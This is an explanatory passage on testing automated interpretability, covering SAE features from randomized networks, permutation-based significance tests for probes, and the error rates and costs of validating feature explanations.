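A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The control scored close to chance, so the test does detect when there is nothing to explain.

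A random network can have explainable features because each token still has its own fixed vector. An SAE can find a direction for a single word even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained networks they became more varied in later layers.

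An explanation of such a feature may deserve its high score, since "the word 'papers'" can be an accurate label. But the explainer often added more. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", and its explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". The feature's strongest examples included people who teach tennis, simulators known as task trainers, and Asics shoes. An untrained network cannot have a concept of people who train others, so the explanation is clearly a rationalization, but a fuzzing test that marks the word "trainers" would do little to expose it.

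*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained subject model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, the SAE's feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values, yet its features scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal, so their features are not necessarily meaningless. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features that varied in frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

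*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers compute a score for the trained network and for *B* randomized ones. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a network's activity, using 100 randomized networks. Probes could predict whether a film review was favourable from every layer of BERT with accuracy well above chance, but no layer gave significantly higher accuracy than the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Much of this information is in the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers.

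The control therefore tests whether training produced what the explanation describes, but not whether the label names the right property. For example, a trained network's fur detector, mislabeled "dogs", would still easily outscore random networks, because they would contain neither a dog detector nor a good fur detector.

### Two error rates and a cost

To interpret a passing score, researchers need to measure how often the test rejects wrong explanations they have planted and how often it rejects explanations they know are right. Suppose 30% of the explanations a method produces are wrong. If a test rejects 60% of the wrong explanations and 10% of the right ones, 12% of all explanations are wrong and pass, and 63% are right and pass. That means 16% of the accepted explanations are wrong. If the test rejects 10% of both kinds, 30% of the accepted explanations are wrong, the same as before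 the test.

Either rate is easy to improve if the other is ignored. A test that rejects every label catches all the wrong ones, and Ma and colleagues' result of zero passes out of 248 may be an example. Because SIEVE sets its cut-off at the average score, it would reject some labels even if all were right, unless they all scored the same.

The planted wrong explanations should also resemble mistakes that explainers make. Oikarinen and colleagues report how metrics respond to corrupted labels, but they corrupt the labels at random, and an explainer would not mistakenly describe a unit as responding to a random half of all dogs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to this. It built 80 artificial features, each with an exact explanation and a reversed one that named the right scenes as active but swapped which of them was stronger. It then compared how reliably several scoring rules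 preferred the exact explanation. A rule called DAME beat a score based on yes-or-no detection by 0.42 and an adapted fuzzing score by 0.76. If 1 is a perfect result and a tie earns half a point, the fuzzing score earned at most 0.24, below the 0.5 expected from choosing at random. However, the experiment tested strength of response and did not include a concept and its cue.

FIND, MAIA's synthetic neurons and SAIA's test models all have known answers, but their results measure how good the agents' descriptions are. They don't measure how often a test rejects deliberately wrong descriptions or mistakenly rejects correct ones. Researchers could measure both rates with SAIA's benchmark by giving the self-evaluation stage the correct description of each reversed model and the wrong, stereotyped one, then counting how many of each it rejects. If it rejected 45 of 50 wrong descriptions, the estimated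 rejection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

Reports of cost are more common but hard to compare. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. InterpAgent used about 23 times as many tokens as its one-pass comparison, and at that ratio EleutherAI's job would cost roughly $30,000. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports tool calls instead of money. Near misses made with an image editor also need someone to check them. At ten seconds per picture and 20 edited pictures per label, checking 1,000 labels would take about 56 hours, so a large project could run this test only on a sample of its labels.
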